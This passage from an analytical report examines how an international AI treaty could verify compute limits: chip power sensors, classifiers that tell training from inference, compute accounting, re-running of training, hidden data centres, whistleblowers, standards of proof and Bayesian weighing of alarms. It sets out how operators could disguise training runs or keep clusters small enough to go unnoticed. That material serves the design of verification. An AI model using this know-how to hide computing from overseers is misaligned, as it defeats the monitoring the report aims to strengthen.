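| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme, because an operator could hide a building from them.

The layers have to show whether the declared work happened as the operator described it, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are data centres that nobody declared. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these the inspectors are worst at checking, so excellent monitoring of declared sites achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build.

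Baker and colleagues considered rules for thousands of chips running for months. They warn that sensors outside the chips suit agreements where a small undeclared fraction of the computing matters little. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's November 2025 agreement is far below the scale they considered and would require much more precision.

### Checking a chip's current against its declaration

The most direct test of the sensor layer so far is *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026). Kimpson clamped a probe to the power cable of one H200 GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip) and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted work was a small language model reading prompts and generating text, plus idle time. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of that work alone, then used it to score each new five-second stretch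 of current by how far it differed from them. Inspectors using this method would not have to guess in advance what forbidden work looks like.

The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods when the chip was training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

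The chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 5,700 an hour at a site with 50,000 chips. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once.

An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran non-AI programs that were not on the list, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. It also flagged a run that did the computations for training but discarded every change to the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. Southland's climate simulations would have set off the same alarm as a secret training run if Southland had not declared them.

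The method depends heavily on the reference recordings, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. Other faults were worse, because the monitor stayed quiet during permitted work and also missed the hidden training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and then run some training themselves to see whether the monitor detects it. Several days are needed because a monitor using a reference from one short session flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days.

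A commercial data centre would be a much harder setting. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, while the largest models have trillions. A company that serves dozens of models would also have to declare and record every one of them, including each new release.

### Telling training from inference

Kimpson's check needs a complete list of permitted work. Other researchers have tried to detect training directly, which inspectors could do without one.

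Training has a physical signature because each step involves more than inference does. The chips run the model on some data (the forward pass), work backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In a large run the chips also pause about once a second to exchange results, and the whole building's power use falls and rises with each pause.

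Three studies looked for this signature at different distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips report about themselves, such as temperature, power and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used an external probe on one H200 chip to record 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the electricity meter of an entire data centre.

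| Study | Length of each observation | Undisguised training | Disguised training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 30 seconds | 98.2% of all work classified correctly | 95% caught on average, but 43–87% for the hardest kind | 3.1% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 5 seconds | 97% of all work classified correctly | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth | Included in the 97% |
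| Kimpson and colleagues | 5 minutes | At least 96% caught | As little as 27% caught for the best disguise, but at least 87% over a whole day | 1% per observation, 0.1% per day-long run |

Gargiulo and Kulp raised the figure from 48–88 per cent to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule that checks for the moment when the weights change.

A false-alarm rate of 3.1 per cent would be a problem at scale. If 10,000 chips were all running inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them as training at any moment. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator can adjust the threshold, though reducing false alarms means missing more training.

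Their results also hold only if the readings are genuine. The operator controls the software that reports the readings, so the chips would need tamper-resistant hardware to protect and sign them. A probe owned by the inspectors avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it and keep the operator away from it.

Kimpson got a more worrying result by running Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on the new recordings. One labelled all of the permitted prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. These errors occurred even though both sets of recordings came from the same model of chip. The 97 per cent figure therefore applies to work like that in the original study, and inspectors could not assume it would hold in a data centre they had never seen.

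Disguising a training run makes it take longer, which helps inspectors. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise cut the speed of training by between 28 and 69 per cent. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against the facility meter required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. An increase of 93 per cent would extend a 30-day run to 58 days, giving inspectors and informants nearly twice as long to notice it. A government that thought the model vital to its security might still accept the delay.

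The facility meter is the least intrusive of the three, since it could sit on the site's incoming power cable. It is also the least tested, and the data behind it came from a simulated data centre. It detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle would trigger it. It works only for training in which all the chips keep in step.

### Adding up the computing

None of these methods measures a run in FLOP. For that, inspectors need *compute accounting*, which means checking that the declared uses of a group of chips add up to all the computing they did. The simplest version described by Baker and colleagues compares the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken:

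chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (FLOP per chip-hour at full speed × share of full speed achieved)

Suppose Southland's 50,000 chips were active for ten weeks, or 84 million chip-hours, and Southland can show that it did 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of declared work. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of full speed, that work took about 56 million chip-hours, leaving 28 million unexplained, enough for another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But if Southland's software was poor and the chips averaged only 25 per cent, the declared work would have taken 89 million chip-hours. That is more than the 84 million available, so no chip-hours would be unexplained, and the inspectors would know that they had slightly underestimated the chips' speed.

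The answer therefore depends on how efficiently the chips run. Baker and colleagues say that chips can run at anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of full speed, depending on the task and the software. Inspectors who assume efficient software will raise false alarms about honest operators whose code is slow, but assuming inefficient software will leave room for hidden work. One proposed remedy is to help slow operators improve their code, though between rivals that would mean giving useful engineering to a competitor.

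Electricity meters give only a rough indication of how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. It ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mainly because calculations with less precise numbers use much less energy. The same electricity use can therefore reflect very different amounts of computing. In the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format.

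If inspectors can also re-run the declared work and observe how the chip was operating, the hidden share falls to 5.9 per cent of capacity. Southland's site could have done 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ten weeks at full speed, so the hidden share would be about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well below the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in Southland's treaty, but 18 times the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI agreement. The 5.9 per cent figure assumes the most favourable conditions for inspectors and comes from laboratory measurements on individual chips, so the hidden share at a real site would probably be larger. Compute accounting looks usable for high thresholds and large sites, but inspectors could not use it to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at a site with tens of thousands of chips.

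### Re-running parts of a declared run

Re-running training is important to compute accounting because it shows that the declared work took place. Inspectors can re-run a short stretch from a saved copy of the model, which should give the same result each time apart from tiny rounding differences. They cannot check a whole run this way, because two honest runs of the same recipe start from different random numbers and end with different weights.

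Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, built a system of this kind for scientific research. During training, the scientist records a digital fingerprint of the saved copies in a ledger that nobody can alter. A random draw selects the stretches that a checker will repeat, but only afterwards. If a fraction *s* of the run is fabricated and the checker repeats *k* stretches, the chance of catching at least one fabricated stretch is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

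The researchers tested the system on 2,700 runs with three small neural networks. It wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of the honest runs, depending on the network. They also tried to detect fabricated runs from training statistics, without repeating any of the training, but the fabricated runs looked no more unusual than the honest ones. An operator's training logs are therefore weak evidence, even if they look normal, until somebody has repeated part of the training.

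The whole procedure cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model again, which would be too expensive for a leading AI system. Most of that cost came from a complete reference run that the checker trained for comparison. Repeating stretches of training took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, so a treaty could keep that step and drop the reference run. Scaling it up would still be a problem, because the tested networks had at most 500,000 weights and rounding differences can grow when thousands of chips work together. Developers can limit these differences to some extent. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on equipment that gives fully repeatable results.

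Baker and colleagues pair re-running with sensors, which cover undeclared work on the same chips.

### Records inside the data centre

The best evidence would be a trustworthy log from the chips. Baker and colleagues describe how *secure boot*, a feature that stops a chip from starting unless it has approved software, could make this possible. The approved software could record every job, including the code, the data and the resulting model, and sign the record with a secret key that the operator cannot read. Inspectors would then know what the chip had trained without inferring it from electricity use.

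Keeping the operator from breaking the protection is difficult. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. In 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired, and replacing 4 million insecure H100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H200, at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If an American company designed the chip, China would have to trust that the US government had not planted a way to forge the chip's records, and the US would need the same assurance about a Chinese chip.

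Network taps would record random samples of the traffic on the cables between machines. They could help detect a large training run because it needs constant communication between chips. Rahman and Tajdari found that training spread over several chips was harder to disguise than training on one. They detected at least 99.6 per cent of it, helped by the patterns of traffic between the chips. But the fastest connections are often built into the same package as the chip, where no one can attach a tap without redesigning the hardware. If the operator encrypts the traffic, inspectors also need the key. Taps further from the chips would capture less of the traffic, and Baker and colleagues think these would mostly support re-running.

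### Chips that nobody declared

All the evidence so far comes from sites that inspectors can reach. For finding out whether there are other sites, the size of the limit matters more than the quality of the sensors.

Under the MIRI agreement, a group of up to 16 H100s needs no monitoring. Each H100 can do about 990 trillion FLOP per second, much the same as an H200, so 16 of them at full speed do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in about 7 days, and the 10²⁴ limit in about two years. Larger hidden groups get there much sooner:

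| H100s | Power | What an outsider could see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed | At 40 per cent of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 16 kW | Nothing; two servers fit in an ordinary room | 2 years | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 29 days |
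| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours | 3 days |

The descriptions of the three larger sites follow *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which estimates that outsiders cannot find a hidden data centre with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. Above that size, a site's cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its area. The paper cites software by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed the ones below. That result comes from one study with only four misses, and it assumes that nobody tried to hide the buildings. Intelligence agencies may do better with their own satellites.

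Satellites can therefore detect runs above a 10²⁶ limit, because those need many thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time. They are of little use for enforcing a 10²⁴ limit, because a site too small to stand out could break it. A photograph also could not show whether a hidden site had trained anything.

Electricity records are similarly ambiguous. AI data centres draw a high, flat load all day, but so do smelters, chip factories and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government had identified by 2024. An AI site drawing only 0.1 megawatts would be hard to identify because millions of ordinary businesses use as much.

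Inspectors could also use chip records. Few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to a registered data centre. Existing chips are harder to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and smaller or unknown owners hold 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave perhaps a million with no known owner. One per cent of a million chips could break the 10²⁴ limit in three days.

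The owner of a chip may also be known when its location is not. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking for large sites rather than trying to find them all. A gap in the records can show that a country has more chips than it declared, but not whether the cause is a secret data centre, a warehouse of unsold stock or a clerical error. By itself, a gap therefore justifies little more than a clarification request.

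### What people can reveal

People know things that no instrument records, such as why an operator built a site or what a computing job with a meaningless name was for. Many people work on a large model. In developers' lists of contributors, Baker and colleagues counted 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Construction workers, chip suppliers and security guards would add to these totals.

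Suppose 300 people know about a secret run, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one will. If the government confines the secret to 30 people, the chance drops to 6 per cent. The true chance could be lower, because a government would choose those 30 for their loyalty. AI systems that write most of the code also reduce the number of people who need to know.

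The people involved also tend to know only part of what happened. An engineer may know about a training run without knowing where the chips are, and an electrician at the site may not know what the chips are used for. Inspectors would have to turn each account into something they can check. If an engineer remembers the name and dates of a job, they can look for it in the logs, and an electrician can tell them which building to visit.

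Potential whistleblowers in a police state could not safely telephone an inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. Employees would read the parts of the declaration about their own work and say whether those parts were accurate. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could tell who had talked. Financial rewards might encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers $600 million in 2023. Because rewards also tempt people to invent accusations, Baker and colleagues propose paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

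Inspectors can also interview staff who don't want to reveal anything and compare their answers. This works best on concrete details, such as who worked the night shift in a particular week, which are hard for a group to rehearse. But staff may contradict each other because they misremember, or agree because they prepared well. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors would make interviews far more reliable, but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

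National intelligence needs no cooperation from the accused country and may be the only way to find a small hidden site. But outsiders have to take it on trust, as US allies did for years over the 9M729 missile. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has an interest in catching the other, but that interest also gives each a motive to exaggerate. An intercepted message would carry more weight as a reason to inspect than as proof before a council.

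### Honest work that looks like a violation

Even complete and accurate evidence can leave room for dispute, because normal AI development does not always divide neatly into permitted and forbidden runs.

Reinforcement learning (training on scored tasks) is the hardest case to classify, because much of its computing goes into producing the attempts. If a developer spends 9 × 10²³ FLOP on attempts and 2 × 10²³ on updating the weights, the run breaks an agreement with a 10²⁴ limit that counts both, but uses only a fifth of the allowance if the agreement counts only the updates. Physical measurements are also harder to interpret, because a chip producing attempts is doing the same thing as one answering customers. Re-running is more complicated too, because one safeguard against fabricated training records is to put the training data in a random order that the developer could not have chosen,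 and that is impossible when the model generates its own data as it learns.

Small experiments can also be hard to tell apart from one large run. Developers use them to try out many settings before a large run. If a company ran 150 experiments of 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, each would be below the level at which MIRI's agreement requires approval, but together they would come to 1.2 × 10²⁴. A power meter would record the total but not how it was divided. The experiments would be separate runs if each began with fresh random weights, but a single run if each continued from where the last one stopped. Inspectors would need the saved models or the code to find out which.

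Developers also continue training existing models. Koopmanschap and Barten list a separate limit for this in the MIRI agreement, 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about 73 days at full speed. Suppose inspectors find a capable model in Southland, and Southland says that it finished the model before the agreement took effect and has made only small improvements since. Nobody would have kept suitable records of the original training run, so inspectors could not check the claim by repeating the run. As a simple precaution, every party could deposit digital fingerprints of its existing large models on the day the agreement begins. In a later dispute, inspectors could then start from a known version and would have to account only for the changes made since.

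*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model can gain abilities that would otherwise have taken a much larger run. The stronger model may run on another company's chips in another country, where sensors would correctly record inference, while sensors at the developer's own site would correctly record a modest training run. To discover the connection, inspectors would need the training data or the other company's customer records. Distillation would be a breach only if the agreement counted the FLOP used to produce the answers, or banned distillation outright.

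Counting rules also have to specify which operations count. Developers usually calculate *model FLOP*, the operations that the mathematics requires. Chips often do more than that, because it can be faster to repeat a calculation than to store the result and fetch it again. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass once raises the total by about a third. A run of 8 × 10²³ model FLOP would then involve about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations on the hardware, which would put it under a 10²⁴ limit by the first count and over it by the second.

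A chip's speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. An A100 has a peak speed of 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, 32 times as many. An H100 doubles its speed from 990 trillion to 1,980 trillion when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. At the higher speed, the unmonitored group of 16 would reach 10²² operations in under four days and 10²⁴ in one year. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 partly addressed this by setting its reporting threshold in "integer or floating-point operations", so developers could not avoid it by using integers.

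An agreement could also state whether repeated operations count and how to treat each number format. It would need an agreed way to convert between estimates from sensors, which respond to everything the hardware does, and developers' figures, which are based on the model's design. These rules would be easy to settle in advance because they reveal nothing secret. After an accusation, each government would favour whichever counting method supported its case.

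## How certain must the evidence be?

None of the treaties described so far states the required certainty as a number. Their councils and inspectors, and the courts, use phrases such as "reasonable grounds" and "fully conclusive", and the same evidence can meet one of these standards but not another.

Southland's 50,000 chips could have done 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ten weeks at full speed, so they crossed the 10²⁶ reporting threshold if they averaged more than about a third of full speed. Suppose the inspectors compare the site with similar ones and estimate a 70 per cent chance that the chips did cross it. On the same report, a council that only has to think a breach more likely than not would find against Southland, but one that has to be fully convinced would not. The burden of proof matters too, because Southland deleted the logs that would have settled the question.

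### From reasonable grounds to full conviction

Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the Board can report a state without proof that it is building a bomb. It is enough that the agency is "not able to verify" that all of the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, cites a declassified American history of the negotiations to explain that the drafters chose this wording because they thought it unrealistic to expect inspectors to prove diversion.

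Read literally, paragraph 19 sets a low bar, since inspectors can never be certain that no material is hidden. Carlson, who once ran Australia's safeguards office, argues that the Board cannot conclude that material was for weapons just because it doesn't know what the material was for. He says the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, which lawyers call the balance of probabilities. But Carlson also writes that paragraph 19 lets the Board act on "sufficient suspicion", which could mean a probability much lower than 50 per cent. He finds it surprising that the IAEA has no accepted definition of either diversion or noncompliance.

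The OPCW's attribution team, which identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, uses the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". The team's first report (OPCW, 2020) defined this as a sufficient and reliable body of information that would lead "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that someone was involved. Lawyers usually consider this a lower standard than the balance of probabilities, because a prudent person can have reasonable grounds to believe each of two rival explanations.

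The phrase sets only a minimum, and the evidence behind a finding can be much stronger. For its fifth report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, according to the OPCW (2026). The standard also rules out some conclusions. In its first report, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks but could not establish the specific chain of command with the required certainty, its coordinator said in remarks published by the OPCW (2020).

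This standard applies only to the team's factual conclusions. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no standard of evidence for the governments that vote on compliance, so a member of the Executive Council can accept the team's report and still vote against a finding of non-compliance, or vote for one on weaker evidence.

The International Court of Justice requires stronger evidence for more serious charges. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain alleged that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's help, and relied largely on the testimony of a former Yugoslav naval officer. In 1949 the court ruled that such a serious charge required more certainty than this evidence provided.

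Britain still won on a lesser charge. Albania controlled the coast, so Britain could hardly obtain direct proof, and the judges allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" as long as they left no room for reasonable doubt. After naval experts tested what lookouts on the shore could see, the Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

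The Court made a similar distinction in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide in the war of 1992 to 1995. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for that charge, and found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had directed them. For Serbia's separate duty to prevent genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, and found that Serbia had failed in that duty.

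| Standard | Who uses it | Would a 70 per cent chance of a breach meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to verify that there was no diversion | IAEA Board | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | OPCW attribution team | Probably |
| Balance of probabilities | Carlson's reading of the IAEA rules; many civil courts | Yes |
| Fully conclusive | International Court of Justice, for the gravest charges | No |

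An AI agreement could use the Court's distinction by including duties whose breach an accuser can prove without evidence that the government ordered it. Parties to the MIRI agreement, for example, promise not to carry out forbidden training runs and not to permit anyone under their jurisdiction to do so. Under the second promise, Northland could win its case by showing that a run took place in Southland, even if it could not show that Southland's government had ordered it.

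### When the accused has to explain

Usually the accuser has to prove its claim and loses if the evidence is insufficient. That is hard on the accuser in a dispute over a data centre, because the accused holds nearly all the evidence. But completely reversing the burden would be just as hard on the accused. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove that no hidden team is working on one. The Security Council nevertheless put roughly this kind of burden on Iraq.

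A fairer rule would make each party account for what it has declared. Chips are countable, so the more of them a country can account for, the fewer it has left for secret work. It is reasonable to ask Southland to explain what 50,000 known chips did for ten weeks, but not to prove that there are no unknown chips.

Under the nuclear rules, the burden of proof shifts to the state when inspectors find something it failed to declare. In Carlson's account, the agency then presumes that the omission may be part of a weapons effort unless the state shows that it was not. The quantity and quality of the material matter, as does any sign of weapons research. Poor training or a weak regulator can be a good enough explanation, and Carlson sees both problems in the South Korean and Egyptian cases. For an undeclared enrichment plant, hardly any innocent explanation would be accepted.

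Paragraph 19 also protects the state by requiring the Board to give it every reasonable opportunity to reassure the agency. A state that ignores this opportunity strengthens the case against itself.

A refusal to let inspectors in can be a breach in itself. Carlson argues that if a state blocks a special inspection, the IAEA Board can find noncompliance without deciding whether the state diverted nuclear material, because the refusal defeats the agreement's purpose. The June 2025 finding against Iran was based on a related failure to provide "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material, as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties*.

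A refusal can also count as evidence of a hidden breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could use it in both ways. The International Court of Justice has been cautious about drawing that inference. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld its ships' orders on grounds of naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from this. In 2007 the court also declined to shift the burden of proof to Serbia, which had blacked out parts of its defence council's records.

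An AI agreement would do better to treat refusal as a breach in itself, because the council then wouldn't have to guess at the motive. This rule would need an exception for genuine obstacles. The IAEA's model agreement has one for safety problems, which nobody had used by 2022. It requires the state and the agency to promptly arrange another way to check.

### The MIRI draft's presumption

Under Article II of the MIRI agreement, any AI development that exceeds the training limits without explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser therefore doesn't need to prove the developer's intent, which would be very hard. It only has to show that the run exceeded the limits without authorisation from the Technical Body, which has a record of what it has authorised.

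The agreement's definition of FLOP also favours the accuser. Inspectors count the operations done or their equivalent in 16-bit numbers, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching number formats.

The presumed motive will often be wrong. Scher and colleagues set the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times that much. The agreement defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A company that went slightly over the limit to build a better translation tool would be presumed to want superintelligence. A state can rebut the nuclear presumption that Carlson describes with a good explanation, but Article II doesn't mention rebuttal.

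This matters most under Article XII, which allows sabotage and military strikes against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. The attacker needs "credible evidence" that such activities are under way or imminent. If it has credible evidence of an unauthorised run slightly over the limit, the presumption means that the run counts as aimed at superintelligence. The attack must still be necessary and proportionate, and it must be a last resort except in an emergency.

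The agreement doesn't define the "credible evidence" it requires before an attack. In ordinary English, evidence is credible if one can reasonably believe it, but the conclusion it supports may still not be probable. The agreement also requires "credible information" before a challenge inspection, so its wording barely distinguishes the grounds for a visit from the grounds for an air strike. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but not its evidence. The Executive Council's later review might find that a strike on an innocent site was unnecessary, but the site would already have been destroyed.

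The presumption would do less harm if it applied only to reversible steps, such as an order to stop a run or admit inspectors. For a strike, the attacker should have to show separately that the run was dangerous. The developer should also have a few days to rebut the presumption, for example by handing over the model for testing.

Article VII has a better rule for cases of doubt. If the Technical Body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about a group of chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This puts the burden on the operator, who is best placed to supply better records, without accusing anyone of a breach. But the United States and China could each veto such a decision, so the rule would be least reliable against them.

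### How much does one alarm prove?

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a secretariat tests data centres, and one check in 1,000 involves a real breach. The test detects 95 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of honest cases, close to the better single-observation sensor results of 2026.

Suppose a test detects 95 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest cases, and that one check in 1,000 involves a breach. In 100,000 checks there would be 100 breaches, of which the test would detect 95. It would also raise 999 false alarms among the 99,900 honest cases. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real. A spokesman could truthfully call the test "95 per cent accurate at detecting cheating" even though more than nine in ten of its alarms were false.

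The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance if innocent)

Before the test, the odds of a breach are 1 to 999. An alarm is 95 times as likely if the country has broken the agreement as if it has not, so an alarm raises the odds to 95 to 999, which is again a probability of about 9 per cent.

When there is no alarm, the probability of a breach falls to about 1 in 20,000. This figure applies only to the sites that inspectors check. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect system that covers 80 per cent of a country's chips, and conclude that whether the other 20 per cent matters is a purely political judgement.

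Suppose the secretariat follows up every alarm with a second test that has the same error rates and whose errors are independent of the first test's. About 90 of the 95 detected breaches would set off the second test, but only about 10 of the 999 false alarms would. A second alarm therefore raises the probability of a breach to about 90 per cent. But if the secretariat required both alarms, it would miss about 10 of the 100 breaches instead of 5.

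The 90 per cent figure depends on the tests being independent, and in a data centre they often would not be. If Southland really did run undeclared climate simulations, they could set off both a probe on a chip's power cable and a meter on the building, because both respond to electricity use. The table shows how the figure changes with the chance that the second test repeats the first one's false alarm, assuming the second test still detects 95 per cent of breaches.

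| Chance that the second test repeats a false alarm | Probability of a breach after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% |

If the second test always gave the same result as the first, right or wrong, the probability would stay at 9 per cent. A different kind of evidence, such as a shipping record or an engineer's account, therefore adds more to a power reading than another power reading would. Similarly, intelligence reports from three governments are worth little more than one report if all three relied on the same defector.

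Harack and colleagues instead use independence to reduce the chance of missing a breach. If a cheater has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another, the chance of getting past both is 1 per cent, assuming the secretariat acts when either check raises an alarm. In the example above, acting on either alarm would miss only one breach in 400, but it would double the false alarms, and only about 5 per cent of alarms would indicate a breach. An agreement can use both rules at different stages. One alarm could be enough to question the operator, while a finding could require both.

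The starting probability matters as much as the test. If an informant's report has already put the probability of a breach at a particular site at 10 per cent, a single alarm raises it to 91 per cent. If the probability started at 1 in 10,000, the same alarm raises it to only 1 per cent. Northland and one of Southland's allies could agree on every measurement and on the reliability of every sensor, and still reach opposite conclusions because they trusted Southland to different degrees beforehand.

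No laboratory can settle that disagreement, but a secretariat can report how much more likely its evidence would be if there had been a breach than if there had not. In this example, it would be 95 times as likely. Each government would then multiply its own starting odds by that figure, and would have to defend those odds openly.

The same method shows how much a refusal proves. Suppose 80 per cent of guilty governments would refuse an inspection, and 20 per cent of innocent ones. A refusal after one alarm would raise the probability of guilt from 9 to 28 per cent. But if innocent governments also feared spies, and 60 per cent of them refused, the probability would rise only to 11 per cent. The Court's caution in the Corfu Channel case therefore makes sense, because navies keep their orders secret whether or not they have done anything wrong.

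### Weighing the two mistakes

A council can make two mistakes. It can find against an innocent party, at a cost of C_f, or clear a guilty one, at a cost of C_m. Call the probability of a breach *p*. If the council makes a finding, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_f. If it makes no finding, the expected cost is *p* × C_m. A finding is the better choice when

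*p* × C_m > (1 − *p*) × C_f

which rearranges to

*p* > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, the balance of probabilities. If a false finding is nine times as harmful as a missed violation, the threshold is 90 per cent. The rule also works for other steps if C_f is the harm from taking the step against an innocent party and C_m is the harm from not taking it against a guilty one. The harm ratios below are invented.

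| Step | C_f to C_m | Probability needed | Justified after one alarm (9%)? | After two independent alarms (90%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | 1 to 99 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the site | 1 to 19 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Find noncompliance | 4 to 1 | 80% | No | Yes |
| Bomb the site | 99 to 1 | 99% | No | No |

An alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten can therefore still justify an inspection. Southland, at 70 per cent, would be inspected but not found to have broken the agreement.

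The rule also partly justifies the International Court of Justice's practice of requiring stronger proof for graver charges. A false charge of genocide does more damage than a false charge of filing a report late, which supports a higher threshold. But missing a graver breach also does more harm, which should bring the threshold back down. A court that rules decades after the event can prevent little, so it can reasonably focus on the harm of a false charge. A council that rules while a forbidden training run is still under way has a stronger reason to accept less certainty.

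The hardest problem is choosing the numbers. Southland would suffer most of the harm from a false finding and Northland most of the harm from a missed violation, so they could reach different thresholds even if both applied the rule honestly. The parties could agree on a threshold when they negotiate the treaty, before either knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

The rule becomes unreliable when the stakes are very large. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction unacceptable. A government that shared their fear might consider a missed violation 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken air strike. Its threshold for bombing would then be just under 0.1 per cent. One check in 1,000 involves a real breach, so if that government followed the rule, it would bomb data centres before any test had raised an alarm.

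This conclusion is absurd, partly because the calculation compares a strike with doing nothing, although an inspection would usually prevent the same harm and do far less damage. The calculation also treats every forbidden run as a catastrophe. The harm from missing a run should be the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the run would cause one, and that chance is tiny for a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP. An air strike on a nuclear power could also lead to a catastrophe, and C_f should include that risk.

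### When the evidence stays inconclusive

A council below its threshold can do more than close the file. Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous evidence, from the mildest to the harshest:

1. Ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts that handles ambiguities as they arise.
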